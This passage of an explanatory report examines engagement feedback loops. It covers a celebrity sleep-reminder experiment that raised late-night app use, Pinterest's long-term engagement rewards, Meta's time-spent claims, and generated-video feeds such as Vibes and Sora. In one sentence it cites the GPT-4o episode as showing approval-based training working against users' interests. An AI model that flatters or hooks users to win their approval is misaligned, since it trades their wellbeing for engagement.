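
Chaimanowong simulated ten rounds in which each generator trained on the previous round's items. Demand had two peaks, at −2 and +2. Without a bonus, items gathered around 0, between the peaks, where there was little demand. The best of the three bonuses he tried kept both peaks and raised the platform's total profit by 8% after the cost of the bonuses. The most generous one raised it by only 2%.

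The scheme assumes that revenue reflects what people want, so if people click on things they don't want, the platform will pay creators to make more of them. Any developer who can copy the platform's content also gets the human work without paying for it, so the platform has reason to pay creators less than their work is worth to later generators.

### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

Field experiments can show how a learning system affects real users, but the best ones so far concern feeds that rank existing content. A Chinese short-video platform tested a campaign to reduce late-night use, for which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m. from 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform ranked these videos slightly higher for a random 10% of its users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos had appeared.

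Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. Late-night use was 14.75% higher and total use 2.18% higher in the group with the boost. Most people in that group never received a reminder, so the effect on those who did was much larger. The researchers estimate that their late-night use nearly doubled. Users who never opened the app at night were unaffected, as expected.

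After the campaign ended, late-night use remained between 3.6% and 6.9% higher over the next eight weeks, while the increase in total use faded after about six. Luo and colleagues think the reminders revealed an interest in celebrities and related subjects that the recommender had missed. The recommender learned from the new clicks and kept showing more of this content after the boost ended.

The lasting change in recommendations fits this explanation, but the details fit less well, since the share of games among recommended videos rose by 3.9% in relative terms over those eight weeks and the share of celebrity entertainment by only 0.6%. Part of the shift may also have come from when people watched, if late-night viewers prefer different subjects. If people had formed a habit of staying up late, that part would have lasted even if the recommender had learned nothing. To separate these causes,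 the platform would have had to stop the recommender from learning for some of the users who got the boost.

The researchers describe the outcome both as a campaign that backfired and as a better match between content and users. The experiment measured only users' activity on the app, so whether they benefited is unclear. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish between content that people value and content that makes it harder to stop watching, and the recommender may have found either kind.

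### Rewards for coming back

Pinterest, where people browse and save pictures, has tried to rank pictures for long-term engagement. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe adding three rewards to its ranking system. The first credits a picture for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session. The second penalises pictures that people open and quickly abandon. The third rewards pictures outside a user's established interests if the user engages with them.

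Pinterest tested the rewards on its home feed with 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks. The first reward increased successful sessions by 0.36% and weekly active users by 0.1%. A session is successful if the user does something such as searching, saving or opening a picture. The third reward raised the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of interest by 0.18%, while saves and time spent also rose. These effects are small, but they show that a platform can reward some variety without losing engagement. The loop studied by Ferbach and colleagues has no reward for variety.

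The second reward initially harmed one group of users. Pinterest counted any view shorter than one second as a bad sign. Its overall figures improved, but engagement and retention began to fall among less active users, for whom views longer than about half a second often led to a save or another useful action. Pinterest then lowered the threshold to half a second for less active users and kept it at one second for the rest. After this change and some retuning, successful sessions rose by 0.16% and total time spent by 0.35%, and neither group lost users. A pooled reward model can likewise hide harm to one group behind a better average.

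Wang and colleagues chose their rewards partly because people with longer sessions return sooner. This is only a correlation, and people who enjoy Pinterest are likely to do both. Nearly all the test results also measure use of Pinterest. The main exception is that people hid and reported fewer pictures after Pinterest set separate limits, which suggests the feed annoyed them less.

Meta's public figures are weaker evidence of cause and effect. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg credited better AI recommendations with a 5% increase in time spent on Facebook that quarter and a 6% increase on Instagram (Axios, *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"*, 2025). In July 2026, Meta again said that better recommendations had led people to spend more time on Instagram (Mehrotra, *Meta used AI to make your Instagram feed harder to quit*, 2026). These statements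 show that Meta considers more time spent a success, but they don't show whether its users are better off.

### Feeds of generated video

A platform with a feed of generated videos could use viewers' reactions to train the model that makes the next videos. Meta launched such a feed, Vibes, in September 2025, and people can remix the videos they see there. OpenAI launched Sora, a social network for generated video, at about the same time and closed it in March 2026.

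OpenAI closed Sora because it used too much computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*. The article's headline suggests that the addictiveness of such feeds was also a reason, but its summary mentions only computing power. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had made himself "addicted" to TikTok to study it for Sora, and deleted the app after scrolling for three hours one Saturday. Those three hours would have counted as a success by any measure of time spent. OpenAI says it designs ChatGPT not to trap users, but the GPT-4o episode showed how training on users' approval can work against that aim.

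There is no public evidence that Meta or OpenAI retrained the generators behind these feeds on viewers' reactions. The table separates services known to do this from those that only rank content.

| Service | What users' reactions are known to change |
|---|---|
| Chinese short-video platform, Pinterest, Instagram, TikTok | The ranking |
| Vibes, and Sora until it closed | The ranking |
| Midjourney's rating parties | The image generator |
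| ChatGPT's thumbs ratings | The chat model, in the April 2025 update |
| Hearts in Meta's chatbot | The chat model, in live tests |

The theory of the retraining loop applies fully only to the services in the last three rows, none of which is a feed. Ranking experiments are still useful evidence about what recorded reactions measure and how a learning system responds to them, but they cannot show whether a generator loses variety.

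In June 2026, a video-editing company counted the generated videos that TikTok showed to new accounts. Such a count measures how much generated material reaches people who have not yet shown any preferences, so it is weak evidence of the effect of users' choices. The company also works in the business it was measuring. The videos could still become part of a feedback loop if developers later trained models on the popular ones, as they did with the pictures in JourneyDB.

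Remixing can narrow a feed even if nobody retrains the generator. Suppose viewers remix the videos they choose, each remix keeps the original's style, and the next round consists of remixes and videos made from scratch. If the styles of the videos made from scratch stay in fixed proportions, the equation for one round of retraining also describes this feed, with the share made from scratch in place of α. The smaller this share, the more the favourite style takes over the feed. But the generator would not have changed, so anyone who asked it for a style that had become rare could still get it.
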